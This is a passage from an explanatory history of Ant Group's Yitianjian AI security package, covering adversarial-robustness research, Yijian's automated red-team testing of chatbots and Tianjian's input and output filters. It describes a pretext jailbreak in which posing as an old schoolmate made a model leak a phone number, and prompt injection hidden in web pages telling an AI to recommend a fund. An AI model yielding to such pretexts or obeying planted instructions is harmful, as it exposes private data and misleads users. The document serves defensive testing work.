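# Ant Group's Yitianjian platform: its origins in AI security testing and its 2023 launch

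## Ant's AI security work and the first Yijian tool, up to 2022

Yitianjian (蚁天鉴), which the Chinese company Ant Group launched in 2023, is a package of two security tools for large AI models. One tool, Yijian (蚁鉴), tests a model for risks. The other, Tianjian (天鉴), screens what users enter into a running model and what the model produces. "Large model" (大模型) is the usual Chinese term for large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, and similar systems that generate text or images. Ant had released the first version of Yijian in September 2022 to test a different kind of AI.

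### Ant Group and its fraud controls

Ant Group grew out of Alipay, the payment service that the e-commerce company Alibaba started in 2004. It became a separate company, Ant Financial, in 2014, with headquarters in Hangzhou, and changed its name to Ant Group in 2020. By June of that year, Alipay had more than 1.3 billion users and 80 million merchants.

No staff could review payments by hand at that volume, so Ant relies on classifiers, programs that sort each payment into one of a few categories, roughly "let through" or "stop". AntTech's *Intelligent Risk Control Enters the 10‑Millisecond Era*, a post from the company's technology blog, summarizes a speech that Li Junkui, then president of Ant's security business group, gave to a finance forum on 18 August 2022. According to the summary, a risk check should ideally take no more than 10 milliseconds, and Ant's system stayed below that across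 billions of transactions a day.

Li said that fraud had shifted since 2016 from account takeovers towards scams and online gambling, where the account holder makes the payment. A thief who takes over an account leaves traces, such as a login from an unfamiliar phone. When the account holder pays, the phone and password are genuine, so the classifier has to work from weaker signals. Criminals had also begun to use AI, and Li spoke of an arms race. One of the five parts of Ant's risk-control system, IMAGE, was "game-theoretic adversarial intelligence", meaning methods that take an opponent's next move into account.

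A fraud classifier therefore faces people who make money by fooling it. If a payment is blocked, they can change a detail and try again. Ant had an obvious reason to look for the weak spots before they did. The OECD's *Ant Group's AI System Prevents Fraud and Protects Millions of Users* (2022), an automated summary of Chinese news reports, reports that Ant intercepted more than 168,000 malicious accounts in six months. That figure doesn't show how many fraudulent accounts got past the system or how many honest customers it stopped.

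### Robustness and adversarial testing

Robustness is how well a model keeps giving correct results when its inputs are noisy or change over time, or when someone alters them on purpose. Adversarial testing means giving a model inputs designed to make it fail, so that its developers can fix the faults.

In an invented example, a payment company tests a fraud classifier on 1,000 past transfers, 500 honest and 500 fraudulent. The classifier passes 480 of the honest transfers and stops 480 of the fraudulent ones, so it is right 96% of the time. A tester then slightly changes each fraudulent transfer in ways a criminal could, such as sending 4,900 yuan instead of 5,000, waiting twenty minutes after login, or mentioning rent in the payment note. All 500 are still fraudulent, but the unchanged classifier now stops only 310. Its accuracy on fraud has dropped from 96% to 62%, though it would still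 score 96% on the ordinary test.

The tester wanted to find the 190 transfers that got through. The developers add them to the training data, labelled as fraud, and retrain the classifier. Suppose the new version stops 450 of a fresh batch of 500 altered transfers but passes only 470 of the 500 honest ones. The company now catches far more disguised fraud but blocks ten more honest transfers, and somebody has to decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile. Testing also has to continue, because criminals will look for alterations that the new version misses.

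AntTech's *Advancing Trustworthy AI to Industrial-Scale Applications*, a 2022 post built around remarks by the Ant department head Wang Weiqiang, lists deliberate attack, noise and drift as ways a model can go wrong. Noise might be a missing location field in a payment record. Drift is a change in the data over time, for instance when millions of people spend differently in the week before the Lunar New Year. According to the post, even minor drift can matter in security work, where the targets are valuable. The post also reports that Ant had built a scoring system for robustness tests across several of its businesses.

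Ant's own researchers were working on attack methods at the time. In October 2022 Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *A2*, a paper from Ant's Tiansuan Lab and Nanjing University, proposed a cheaper way to generate strong attacks for adversarial training, in which developers build the attack into the training of the model. The standard statement of the problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S}\; l\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

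Here x is an input, y its correct label and f the model, with parameters θ. The inner part looks for the change δ, within a permitted set S, that makes the model's error l largest. The outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce the average of this worst-case error over the data.

Finding the exact worst change is computationally intractable, so attackers approximate it. They calculate which direction of change raises the error, take a small step that way, move the result back into the permitted set if it falls outside, and repeat. The usual method, called PGD, takes the same kind of step each time. More steps make the attack stronger but proportionally increase the computation needed for training. Xu and colleagues instead trained their attacker, A², to choose the kind and size of each step to suit the example and the model.

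Xu and colleagues tested the attacks on four publicly available models that had already undergone adversarial training. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. An attack could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 255, which a person would hardly notice. The figures are the percentages of pictures that each model still classified correctly. The A² column is for the version with the wider choice of step sizes.

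| Model | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | A², 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 83.07 | 53.76 | 53.28 | 53.24 |
| TRADES-AWP | 85.36 | 59.64 | 59.49 | 59.34 |
| MART-AWP | 85.60 | 59.52 | 59.29 | 59.25 |
| RST-AWP | 88.25 | 64.14 | 64.03 | 63.97 |

The big drop is between the first column of figures and the rest, with even hardened models losing 24 to 30 percentage points. The attacks differ very little by comparison. A² did slightly more damage in 20 steps than PGD did in 100, by at most 0.15 points. Its main advantage is that it needs less computation.

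In AntTech's *Automated Attacker A² for Enhancing Model Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Ant presented such attacks as a security problem for its own services. But payment records differ from photographs in ways that matter to an attacker. A photograph is made of thousands of values of one kind, and an attacker can change any of them slightly. A payment record mixes amounts, dates and categories that depend on one another, so changing one transfer also changes the day's total. According to the abstract of *TabAttackBench*, a benchmark for attacks on data in tables, methods developed on images do not carry over easily because of these mixed and interdependent columns. The percentages in the table above show how fragile an accurate model can be, but not how Ant's fraud classifiers would have fared.

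### Four aims and a starting date

Ant grouped robustness with explainability, privacy protection and fairness as the four aims of "trustworthy AI". AntTech traces these aims to business needs, regulation and corporate responsibility, in a mix that varies by aim.

Explainability means that people can find out why a model gave a particular answer. Ant said this became more pressing as deep neural networks replaced simple models. The company tried to improve explainability by combining its models with knowledge graphs, which are structured records of facts and the relations between them. Privacy protection and fairness had more to do with the law, and Ant cited China's Personal Information Protection Law and Data Security Law and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. It said it measured unfair treatment in search, marketing, security and credit scoring, and tracked the results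 on dashboards.

Ant dates the start of its AI security work to 2015. The date appears in a March 2023 article by the Chinese news site 环球网, *Gartner发布金融领域AI影响力雷达,蚂蚁、谷歌、微软等成为全球代表厂商* (2023), and in a case study of Ant's tool that the AI company SenseTime (2024) included in a report on trustworthy large models. Neither text mentions a project, a team or a publication from 2015. The claim rests on Ant's word, though it may well be true in a loose sense, since a payment company would have been defending its fraud models by then.

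In 2019 Ant and Zhejiang University set up a joint financial-technology centre, whose first laboratory dealt with data security and privacy. In December 2020 that laboratory published a white paper on AI security, which ran to nearly 60,000 words and took almost a year to produce. According to Zhejiang University (2020), the white paper sorted known threats into attacks on models, on data and on the systems that carry them, and compared the available research for different kinds of attacker.

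By July 2021 Ant was including AI security in its dealings with outside researchers. A list of research topics from Ant Group (2021) on the China Computer Federation's website had an entry for AI attack and defence and trustworthy AI, alongside others on explaining the results of algorithms and on sample bias in risk-control decisions. That December an Ant team won one track of a 1,635-team image-matching competition run jointly by the NeurIPS conference and Facebook AI. In AntTech's *Robust AI*, the company presented the winning model as useful for content security, where people alter banned pictures to get them past filters, and claimed that it cut the risk from such images by 80%.

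### The people and units in 2022

Wei Tao had the broadest responsibilities. Ant Group's English press release for the Yijian launch lists Wei as the group's vice president and chief technology security officer. Wei was already a vice president in 2020, and co-directed the joint laboratory with Professor Kui Ren of Zhejiang University. In November 2025, China Daily (2025) reported that Wei held the same two titles and chaired Ant Misuan, a subsidiary that works on encrypted computing.

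Li Junkui's security business group handled fraud control for the company. Wang Weiqiang, who spoke for Ant on trustworthy AI at the time of the launch, was director of what AntTech's post calls the Large-Scale Security Machine Intelligence Department. Wang, listed under the Tiansuan Lab, also worked on the research behind the launch and co-wrote the A² paper with seven others. Li's and Wang's titles come from English digests of Chinese posts, and other translations may word them differently.

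These units were part of a larger research organization at Ant. AntTech's *Ant Group's 2022 Technical Highlights*, a company review, reports nine security laboratories working on subjects from risk control and digital identity to investigating online crime.

### The launch of Yijian

Ant presented Yijian, which some translations call "AntJian", on 1 September 2022 at Shanghai's annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC). Ant launched the tool with Tsinghua University and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry. Ant's two other announcements at the conference were a graph database called TuGraph and a platform for computing on private data.

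According to OPPO Amber Lab's *How the World AI Conference Shaped the Future of Trustworthy AI*, an account from the phone maker OPPO's security laboratory, CAICT co-hosted the forum where Ant launched the tool, and its chief engineer announced a scheme there for evaluating trustworthy AI products. AntTech's *Ant Security's Tianjian Content Risk Control System Receives Five‑Star Rating* reports that CAICT also gave its top rating for 2022 to an Ant content-moderation system already called Tianjian. None of this is improper, but it means that CAICT was a partner in Yijian and its name on the tool cannot count as an outside check. It is unclear how the partners divided the work. According to Ant's press release, all three launched the platform, but the later case study in SenseTime's report credits its development to Ant and Tsinghua alone.

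Ant Group described the platform as a single service that took developers from adversarial tests to "defense and reinforcements". In the invented example above, that would cover both finding the 190 missed transfers and repairing the classifier. The company said developers could identify a model's risks with one click. But the first public version of Yijian, opened in September 2022, offered only robustness evaluation, which addressed one of the four aims of trustworthy AI. More functions were to follow.

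Yijian covered four types of data: text, images, tables and sequences. A sequence is ordered data, such as the successive payments from one account. Transaction data naturally takes the form of tables and sequences, so their inclusion fits a tool that came out of fraud control. Ant called Yijian the industry's first industrial-grade security testing platform for all data types, by which it meant these four. In its launch material, Ant did not compare Yijian with other testing tools to support the claim that it was first.

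The robustness tests were free for developers, according to AntTech's *Highlights from the 2022 World AI Conference*. Whether the code was open source is less certain. The English digest of Wang's post lists Yijian among the platforms that Ant had made open source. The press release uses that term for TuGraph and Ant's privacy-computing framework, but describes Yijian only as a platform on which developers could run evaluations. The press release is the better source because it is Ant's own English text, and it suggests that Yijian was a free service.

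Ant said that its own computing engines could improve performance "by dozens of times". A large speedup could cut a job from days to hours, because a strong attack may need a hundred steps for every input and a thorough test runs many attacks on many inputs. But Ant did not say what it had compared the engines with, on which hardware, or for which models and attacks, and nobody can check the figure without a baseline. The release also did not name the attack methods in the engines, so the A² paper shows what Ant's researchers could do, but not what Yijian contained. AntTech added in its review of the year that the platform drew on more than 1,000 AI-related patents, though the number of patents does not show how many faults the platform found.

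Ant launched the first Yijian in Shanghai three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. This version tested robustness, and its text tests were for models that classify text, as a spam filter does, rather than models that generate it. A classifier chooses from a fixed set of answers, one of which is correct, so a tester can alter the input and count the mistakes. A chatbot's reply has no single correct version, and it can be fluent and relevant but still harmful. Ant added tests for generative models in Yijian 2.0, in July 2023.

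## Yijian 2.0 and the testing of generative models, July 2023

Testers need another way to judge a chatbot when there is no single correct reply to compare its answer with. If a user asks whether to take out a loan, thousands of differently worded replies would be fine, but many others would be misleading or illegal. Testers face the same difficulty with image generators.

Researchers can sometimes get round this by comparing answers. *多模态人工智能模型*, a University of Hong Kong study by 蒋, 李 and colleagues, covers 22 models that generate images. Experts with art training compared pictures in pairs for their match with the prompt, their plausibility and their beauty. The team then ranked the models with the Elo system from chess, in which beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one. Comparison works for quality but not for safety, because the better of two answers may still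 reveal somebody's address. The team tested safety with prompts sorted by type of risk, such as discrimination, illegal activity and invasion of privacy, and a test of that sort needs a verdict on each answer.

Testing is harder because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a refusal one time and a leak the next. If a model leaks a phone number 5% of the time, a tester who asks once will probably miss the fault, while one who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64).

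Ant's Wang Weiqiang co-led the working group behind *AI 安全白皮书* (2023), a white paper on AI security from CSA大中华区, the Greater China branch of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The group described generative models as black boxes, both in training and in generating content. It also reported, without giving figures, that models with more freedom in their answers showed more bias and more "hallucinations" (fluent but untrue statements).

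### The launch in Shanghai

Ant responded by using one generative model to test another. It launched Yijian 2.0 with Tsinghua University on 7 July 2023, at a forum on trustworthy AI during that year's WAIC. According to 环球网's *蚂蚁集团发布AI安全检测平台“蚁鉴2.0” 可实现用生成式能力检测生成式模型* (2023), the platform offered developers worldwide free tests of explainability, robustness and the safety of generated content. The robustness test came from the 2022 version, and the other two were new. The conference listed the tool among its star exhibits.

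Developers did not have to write any code. They connected their model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Ant promised that the tool would find the model's weak points with one click, and suggested it for finance, education, culture, healthcare and e-commerce.

Ant again claimed to be first in the industry, this time with a testing platform that covered all data types and was already in industrial use. Eleven days later a competitor, SenseTime (2023), announced SenseTrust, a similar set of tools covering data processing, model evaluation and application governance.

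### One privacy test, step by step

The reporters 徐 and 张 (2023) saw the tool at work on Ant's stand two days before the launch. Their article in the Shanghai newspaper *Wen Hui Bao*, *从实验室走向应用场，秀出新技能*, describes a test for one category of risk, the leaking of personal information.

Once the category was chosen, Yijian generated questions. It first asked the model for its owner's phone number, and the model refused on privacy grounds. Yijian then reworded the request completely, posing as an old schoolmate who had lost touch, and the model gave the number.

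Staff told the reporters that Yijian used ten-odd methods of varying difficulty and could generate millions of such questions. Li Junkui compared the tool to a "security hacker" who looks for faults 24 hours a day, and to an examiner testing an athlete, with each improving through the contest. Both may improve this way, but an automatic examiner can also keep repeating the same kinds of trick. Ant did not name the methods or the model that wrote the questions, so outsiders could not tell how wide the range of tricks was.

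Collecting the answers is the simplest step. The tested model replies through the API, and Yijian needs only the text of the reply. A company can therefore have its model tested without sharing the model's parameters, which a PGD attack would require.

Ant explained almost nothing about the next step, judging the model's response. When a chatbot produces a phone number, it may be somebody's real number or an invented one. A check for any eleven digits, the length of a Chinese mobile number, would count both as leaks, while a check for the real number requires having that number beforehand. 徐 and 张 write that the model leaked the information, but they don't explain how anyone established that the phone number was genuine.

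People could review the answers by reading them, but not millions of them. Keyword lists are fast but miss paraphrases. A trained classifier or another language model can take meaning into account but will also make mistakes. For screening the output of a deployed model, CSA大中华区 recommends a "red line" knowledge base and automatic content moderation. Yijian may have evaluated test answers in a similar way, but Ant did not describe its method at the launch or report how often its results matched human judgments.

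Even a fairly good judge can distort the result. In a hypothetical test, a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 are unsafe. The judge catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 safe answers, or 198. The developers see 288 reported failures, more than two thirds of them false, and miss ten unsafe answers. If they retrain the model on all 288, they also teach it to refuse harmless requests.

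At the end of the test, Yijian produced a report that developers could use to repair the model. AntTech's *Ensuring Trustworthy and Secure AI*, an English digest of a talk by Yijian's technical lead, Sun Bowen, at the 2023 Pujiang Innovation Forum, describes the next stage. Developers test the model before release and add training examples based on the risks they find. After release, they reconstruct attacks to learn how the attacks worked.

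For the phone number, the new training examples might pair various pretexts with polite refusals. CSA大中华区 describes two ways to retrain the model. Developers can fine-tune it on instructions and answers that have passed a safety review, or use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers to train the model towards the safer ones.

A sensible retest would use new pretexts, such as the requester claiming to be a courier or a worried aunt, because the model may have learned to refuse only supposed schoolmates. It would also include a few requests for public phone numbers, such as a bank's hotline, to check for excessive refusals. Ant did not mention such a check when it launched the tool.

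### Content, data and ethics

Ant sorted the risks into three classes: content safety, data security and ethics. 环球网 gives personal privacy, ideology, crime, and bias and discrimination as examples, without assigning them to classes. Privacy most naturally belongs under data, ideology and crime under content, and bias and discrimination under ethics. Some requests would fit more than one class. For example, a user who asks for a neighbour's medical records to blackmail that neighbour is seeking both private data and help with a crime.

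Ideology was a standard item in China, though it is the entry foreign readers are least likely to expect. Two months before the launch, China's national committee for information security standards (全国信息安全标准化技术委员会) published *人工智能安全标准化白皮书（2023版）* (2023). The white paper lists online ideological security first among the new risks of generative AI, ahead of data security and personal information.

On 13 July 2023, six days after the launch of Yijian 2.0, China published its interim measures on generative AI services. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites the subversion of state power or damages the country's image. Ant and Tsinghua are both listed among the drafters of a later national standard on generative AI safety, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated into English.

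Chinese companies had a practical reason to run such tests before releasing a model. According to AntTech's *Key Insights from Wang Weiqiang’s Speech on Large‑Model Security*, Wang said in a talk that December that content controls used to deal mainly with what users posted, but responsibility now fell on model providers and internet platforms.

Ant offered the test worldwide, but its mixture of criteria is awkward for foreign developers. A leaked phone number is a fault in any country, but an answer that breaks Chinese political rules may be accurate and legal elsewhere. A single safety score would combine these two kinds of failure, so a foreign developer would need the results by category. Ant did not publish the ideology questions or the standard for a correct answer.

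### The size of the test library

At the Pujiang forum, Sun said Yijian had more than a million test cases and dozens of methods for provoking bad answers, and divided its three classes of risk into 199 subcategories, according to AntTech. The platform covered text, images and combinations of the two. It also had a separate function for recognizing AI-generated text, images and video, which processed video by extracting frames and transcribing the speech.

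These figures do not quite match those given in Shanghai in July, when staff at the stand cited ten-odd methods and millions of questions, and 环球网 reported hundreds of risks. Ant may have added methods in between or counted them differently. The number of questions is also not fixed, because the tool can always generate more. In December Wang gave a daily figure instead, saying that Yijian 2.0 generated tens of thousands of test samples a day.

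None of this shows how well the tool worked. A thousand versions of the schoolmate trick, each with a different school, would add a thousand cases to the library but might expose only one weakness.

### The explainability test

The second new test in Yijian 2.0 graded the quality of explanations of a model's decisions. Developers already had several ways to produce such explanations. CSA大中华区 describes one, which is to change a single feature of the input and watch how the output changes. If a credit model's score jumps when the tester raises the applicant's income but barely moves when the tester changes their address, income evidently carries more weight. The test used visualization, logical reasoning and causal inference together with expert knowledge, and had seven dimensions and more than 20 measures. 环球网 names three of the dimensions, completeness, accuracy and stability, but does not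 define them.

A hypothetical loan application shows what the three words might mean in practice. A model scores the applicant 40 points below average, and the explanation attributes 25 points to low income and 10 to late payments. The explanation accounts for 35 of the 40 points, so it is 87.5% complete. To check accuracy, the tester raises the income in the record to average and sees whether the score rises by about 25 points. To check stability, the tester submits a second applicant, identical except for a few yuan in savings, and expects nearly the same explanation.

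A model could get a high mark on this test and still be unfair. A credit model that penalizes people for the district they live in discriminates even if its explanation accurately lists district as a factor. It is also unclear how far the test applied to chatbots. Ant presented it as a test for AI systems in general, but the reasons behind a paragraph of generated text are much harder to divide into points than those behind a credit score.

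### The initiative and the white paper

At the same forum, CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Wuhan University, Ant and others proposed an initiative on trustworthy AI-generated content (《AIGC可信倡议》), which dozens of organizations joined. It called for an international framework to deal with the economic, security, privacy and data problems of generative AI, and for the use of trustworthy data, software and computing methods. In Chinese usage, an initiative (倡议) is a non-binding public appeal.

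CAICT, Tsinghua and Ant also published a white paper on trustworthy AI at the forum. According to AntTech's *2023 Trusted AI White Paper*, the presenters were Liao Yunfa, director of CAICT's East China branch; Li Qi, an associate professor at Tsinghua; and Zhang Tianyi, deputy general manager of Ant's machine intelligence department. Li Qi said the paper was meant to encourage balanced research and application and to support outside regulation.

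The white paper has five chapters. The first covers the new stage in AI development and its governance around the world, and the second surveys industry practice on robustness, explainability, fairness, data and privacy. The third covers attacks, security risks and fairness in large models. The fourth is the most relevant to Yijian because it covers testing tools and frameworks, with case studies, and the fifth makes recommendations. Two of the three publishers had launched such a tool the same day, and the third, CAICT, had been a partner in the 2022 version. The white paper presents its publishers' views on how AI should be tested, but it was not an independent review of Yijian.

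## The launch of Yitianjian and the release of Bailing, late 2023

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, less than six weeks after Ant presented Yijian 2.0. Article 17 requires a company to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service can shape public opinion or mobilize people. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解石坡 and 赵攀, 2023), written for the law firm Han Kun, calls these duties the core regulatory requirements for such products. The measures apply to services for the public in China, so a company can try out a model internally first.

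解石坡 and 赵攀 report that on 31 July a leading app store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps with ChatGPT services. It told developers that they lacked the licences required by China's existing rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-made or AI-altered content).

English-language news reports tend to call the process government approval, while the Chinese term means filing (备案), but the difference is smaller than it sounds. According to the Guangzhou city government's guide *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a company that files an algorithm submits details such as its type and field of use, along with the company's own assessment of its security. A large model needs a separate filing. The provincial internet regulator forwards the application to the Cyberspace Administration of China, which publishes a number for each model that gets through. The guide links to a list from April 2024, so some details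 may have been different when Ant applied.

These rules did not require anyone to use a tool like Yijian. But a company that assesses its own model needs test results, and once the model is in public use, the company needs a way to keep illegal content out of the answers. Yijian addresses the first need and Tianjian the second.

### From the financial model to Bailing

On 8 September 2023 Ant Group (2023) unveiled a large language model for finance at the INCLUSION Conference on the Bund in Shanghai. It also introduced two applications, Zhixiaobao 2.0 (支小宝), a financial assistant for consumers, and Zhixiaozhu 1.0, an assistant for finance professionals. According to *Ant Unveils Financial Large Language Model*, an article on Alibaba's news site Alizila, Ant fine-tuned its own general-purpose model and drew on more than 600,000 instructions from the industry. Ant said the financial model beat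 general-purpose models in five areas, including compliance, but it measured this with its own benchmark, Fin-Eval.

The public could not use Zhixiaobao 2.0 yet. The Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 reported that Ant had tested the assistant internally for nearly half a year and would launch it after completing the filing. Wang Jun, president of Ant's wealth business group, said that "fence" technology (圍欄技術) kept the assistant's content safe and compliant with financial rules, so Ant already had some kind of filter around a model in September. "Fence" is also the name of the first of Tianjian's three defences.

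Alibaba completed the process before Ant. It announced on 13 September that its model Tongyi Qianwen was open to the public after registration with the authorities, as Caixin's *Alibaba Opens AI Model to Public* (2023) reports. Ant followed on 6 November, when Xu Peng, a vice president, said in a statement that the company would use its model Bailing (百灵) across its services. Caixin's *China Clears Ant to Roll Out AI Services* (2023) and Insurance Journal's *Alibaba’s Ant Receives Chinese Government Nod to Roll Out AI Services* (2023) carry nearly the same text, which Caixin credits to Bloomberg, so they count as one source. RTTNews' *Alibaba's Ant Group Gets Chinese Govt Approval To Release AI Products* (2023), which relies on other reports, adds that Ant planned several products based on Bailing.

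Bailing was probably the general-purpose model behind the financial one, though 鉅亨網 does not name that base model. At the September conference, Xu had described the base model as a Transformer, the usual design for language models, but with a "prefix" structure that set it apart from ChatGPT. In a prefix model, each word of the user's question can affect how the model processes every other word, including earlier ones, but the model still generates its answer one word at a time.

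The family later took the name Ling, and Ant Group (2025) calls it "Ling (also known as BaiLing)". The link to 2023 is less clear because Ant Group's undated model page, *Ling-3.0-flash-Fin*, presents a much newer model as the family's first with enhanced training in finance. Ant may not count the 2023 financial model as part of the family.

### The first mentions of Yitianjian

The name Yitianjian (蚁天鉴) combines the names of the two tools. 蚁 means "ant", and both tools' names end in 鉴, which can mean a mirror or the act of examining something. Ant was already using the name Tianjian for a content-moderation system in 2022, before the package existed. It is unclear how much of that system went into the defence tool for large models.

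The package name probably first appears in a speech Wang Weiqiang gave on 19 December at the AI Innovation and Governance Conference in Guangzhou. According to AntTech's English digest, which renders the name as "Ant Tianjian", Wang presented the solutions as one publicly available package. The digest gives no year, so the year has to be inferred, but it is almost certainly 2023. It cannot be earlier, because Wang described Yijian 2.0. December 2024 is unlikely, because Ant was already using the package name by 5 July 2024, when it released a white paper. AntTech's July post about the white paper, *2024 Large Model Security Practice Whitepaper Unveiled at the World AI Conference* (2024), is the earliest mention of the name with a certain date.

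Ant's other texts from 2023 suggest that the technology existed before the name. At that year's Pujiang forum, Sun Bowen, Yijian's technical lead, described the same three defences, but AntTech's summary of the talk presents them as part of Yijian and mentions neither Tianjian nor Yitianjian. Ant's case study in the December 2023 report that SenseTime published with CAICT also covers only Yijian 2.0. Work on drafting the report began in September, so Ant may have written its entry before it settled on the new name, or it may have chosen to present only the testing tool.

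The exact date of Yitianjian's first announcement is unconfirmed, as is the idea that Ant announced it in the same statement as Bailing's clearance. Xu's statement of 6 November, as Caixin and Insurance Journal report it, concerned Bailing. The two events are easy to connect because both date from the last months of 2023 and Ant used Yitianjian to protect its own assistant, Zhixiaobao. AntTech's *2024 Generative Large Model Security Assessment White Paper Released* (2024) names Zhixiaobao as a protected product and lists Yijian and Tianjian as Yitianjian's two parts.

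Xu Peng spoke for Bailing, while Wang Weiqiang, chief scientist of Ant's Security Lab, presented the security package. The CSA Greater China Region credits the lab as a contributor to its AI security white paper of the same year. Wang told the Guangzhou audience that security had to be both "fast", in finding and removing malicious content, and "slow", in building lasting trust in AI systems.

### One question and three defences

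Failures that Yijian finds before a model's release, or that Tianjian finds while the model is in use, can become training examples for the next version. AntTech's digests describe each of Tianjian's defences in only a few words, so an example helps to show how they could work.

Suppose a user writes to a financial assistant, "My mother's chat group says the Golden Crane fund guarantees 12% a year. How do I move her 200,000 yuan into it today?" The user also includes the mother's identity number in case the fund needs it.

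**Fence defence** looks for what Sun called "atomic" risk intents in the user's input, presumably the smallest separate requests within it. This message contains a claim about an investment, a request for help with a transfer and an identity number. A filter that judges the message as a whole might let it pass because it reads like ordinary family business. If the filter checks each part separately, it can hide the identity number, mark the transfer as risky and still let the assistant answer the rest.

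**Rapid defence** means updating the protection quickly when a new risk appears. The police might have exposed Golden Crane as a fraud that morning, long after the model's training ended. Retraining could take days or weeks, but staff can add the fund's name to a list in minutes. Quick rules are often crude, though. A rule that blocks every message containing "Golden Crane" also blocks the user who asks whether the fund is a scam and especially needs an answer. Ant did not say how quickly it could make such changes or how it checked them.

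**Scenario defence** takes into account the type of application and the earlier messages. In a financial assistant, a message about a guaranteed 12% return calls for a warning, and instructions for the transfer could cost the family its savings. In a writing tool, the same message might be dialogue for a story about fraud. If the user has just explained that they are preparing a class for pensioners about scams, a refusal would be unhelpful.

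Instead of blocking a question, the system could give a prepared answer. Wang described a safety knowledge base and modules with answers to risky questions, which the guardrails use when they evaluate a query. The assistant could then explain that guaranteed high returns are a common sign of fraud and advise the user to call the police before sending any money. If the model writes its own answer, Tianjian can screen it before it reaches the user. Ant did not publish the order of the checks. "Fence" and "guardrail" may well be two translations of one Chinese word.

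Several layers of filtering catch more harmful questions than one, but they also block more harmless ones. If each of three filters stops 90% of harmful questions and their errors are independent, only one harmful question in 1,000 gets past all three (0.1³). If each also blocks 1% of harmless questions, the three together block about 3% (1 − 0.99³), or nearly 30,000 in every million. In practice, more than one harmful question in 1,000 will usually get through, because the filters' errors are rarely independent. For example, a user who replaces a sensitive word with characters that sound the same may get past every filter that relies on the written text.

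Attacks can also reach a model through material other than the user's question. SenseTime and CAICT describe several kinds of prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text to override a model's instructions. An attacker can do this directly in conversation, for example by inventing a role for the model to play, or indirectly, by hiding instructions in a web page or file that the model later reads. A page about Golden Crane might contain an instruction, invisible to readers, for any AI system to recommend the fund. The user's question would be harmless, so a check of the input would find nothing wrong. AntTech's digests of the two talks do not mention any screening of such outside material, so in that case the protection would depend on the check of the answer.

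If the assistant explained how to make the transfer, the developers could retrain it on similar questions, as with the leaked phone number, and test it again with Yijian. Until the new version was ready, they could quickly add a rule to Tianjian to handle such questions.

Combining tests with defences, as Ant did, was becoming normal among China's large AI companies by the end of 2023. In its report with CAICT, SenseTime describes an "AI firewall" in SenseTrust that filters suspected attacks without retraining. Baidu's entry covers the security of data, models and content, along with an internal team that regularly attacks the company's own models.

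### Cleaner data and alignment training

Tianjian operates outside a model and does not change it. Alongside the package, Ant described two ways to make the model itself safer before any filter is needed.

The first was to clean the training data. A model trained on scam messages and leaked personal records can reproduce them. Wang said Ant had a pipeline that could screen billions of risk samples a day and label them in detail, and that this significantly reduced the raw model's "risk rate". The size of the reduction is unknown without the rates before and after.

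SenseTime and CAICT list keyword rules and language models as ways to find such material, the same options as for judging a chatbot's answers. Developers also have to decide how much to remove. If they delete every text about fraud, the model may never produce a scam message, but it may also fail to recognize one when a customer pastes it in. Detailed labels help because they let developers separate a newspaper's warning about a scam from the scam itself.

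The second was alignment training, which adjusts a model's behaviour towards what people want from it. Besides fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, Wang listed two variants. One, RLAIF, uses another AI model instead of people to judge which answers are better. This makes comparing large numbers of answers cheaper, but the trained model can inherit the judging model's blind spots.

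The other variant, RRHF, uses ranked answers without the reinforcement-learning step. The developers collect several answers to a question and score them. Training then penalizes the model whenever it considers a worse answer more likely than a better one:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max\big(0,\; p_i - p_j\big)$$

Here r is an answer's score and p is the average log-probability the model gives to the answer's tokens (words or parts of words). A p closer to zero means a more likely answer. Suppose the instructions for the Golden Crane transfer have a low score but a p of −0.8, while the warning has a high score and a p of −1.1. The penalty is −0.8 − (−1.1) = 0.3. Training reduces it by making the warning more likely and the instructions less likely, and the penalty disappears once the warning is at least as likely as the instructions. A second term, not shown in this formula, trains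 the model directly on the best answer.

Wang also mentioned suppressing risks in images and using the safety knowledge base to guide answers towards "positive values", a phrase that has a political as well as an ethical meaning in China. Ant did not say who scored the answers or by what standard, which matters because the model learns whatever ranking the developers give it.

### Detecting AI-made media

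Along with the package, Ant presented a detector for AI-generated media, which Sun had already described as part of Yijian. Being able to tell a customer's real face from a generated one matters to a payment company. Wang also said that model providers and platforms had a duty to label AI-generated content.

Wang said that the detector covered text, images, audio and video, and sorted material in stages. For text, Sun mentioned features based on parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, which generated writing may use in slightly different patterns from human writing. A light edit can blur the difference. Ant's case study in SenseTime's report lists only images and text. According to the case study, Ant used generative models to produce terabytes of samples so that the detector could learn the traces that common generators leave.

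With this approach, a detector that has learned the traces of one year's image models may miss those of the next year's. Developers of a generator can instead put an invisible watermark in its output, but SenseTime and CAICT note that cropping or re-editing can make the mark unreadable. Watermarks also don't help when developers choose not to add them, so detectors still have to handle the harder cases. SenseTime claims more than 99% accuracy on mainstream test sets for its own detector of forged images of people. Ant's entry in the same report has no accuracy figure.

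## Ant's public claims and the evidence for them, 2023 to 2026

Ant announced the media detector and at least one other product without accuracy figures. Its claims from 2023 were of three kinds: that a product was the first of its type, that it worked on a large scale, and that it made models safer. The safety claims matter most to a company choosing a security tool, but Ant published the least evidence for them.

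### What outsiders could check

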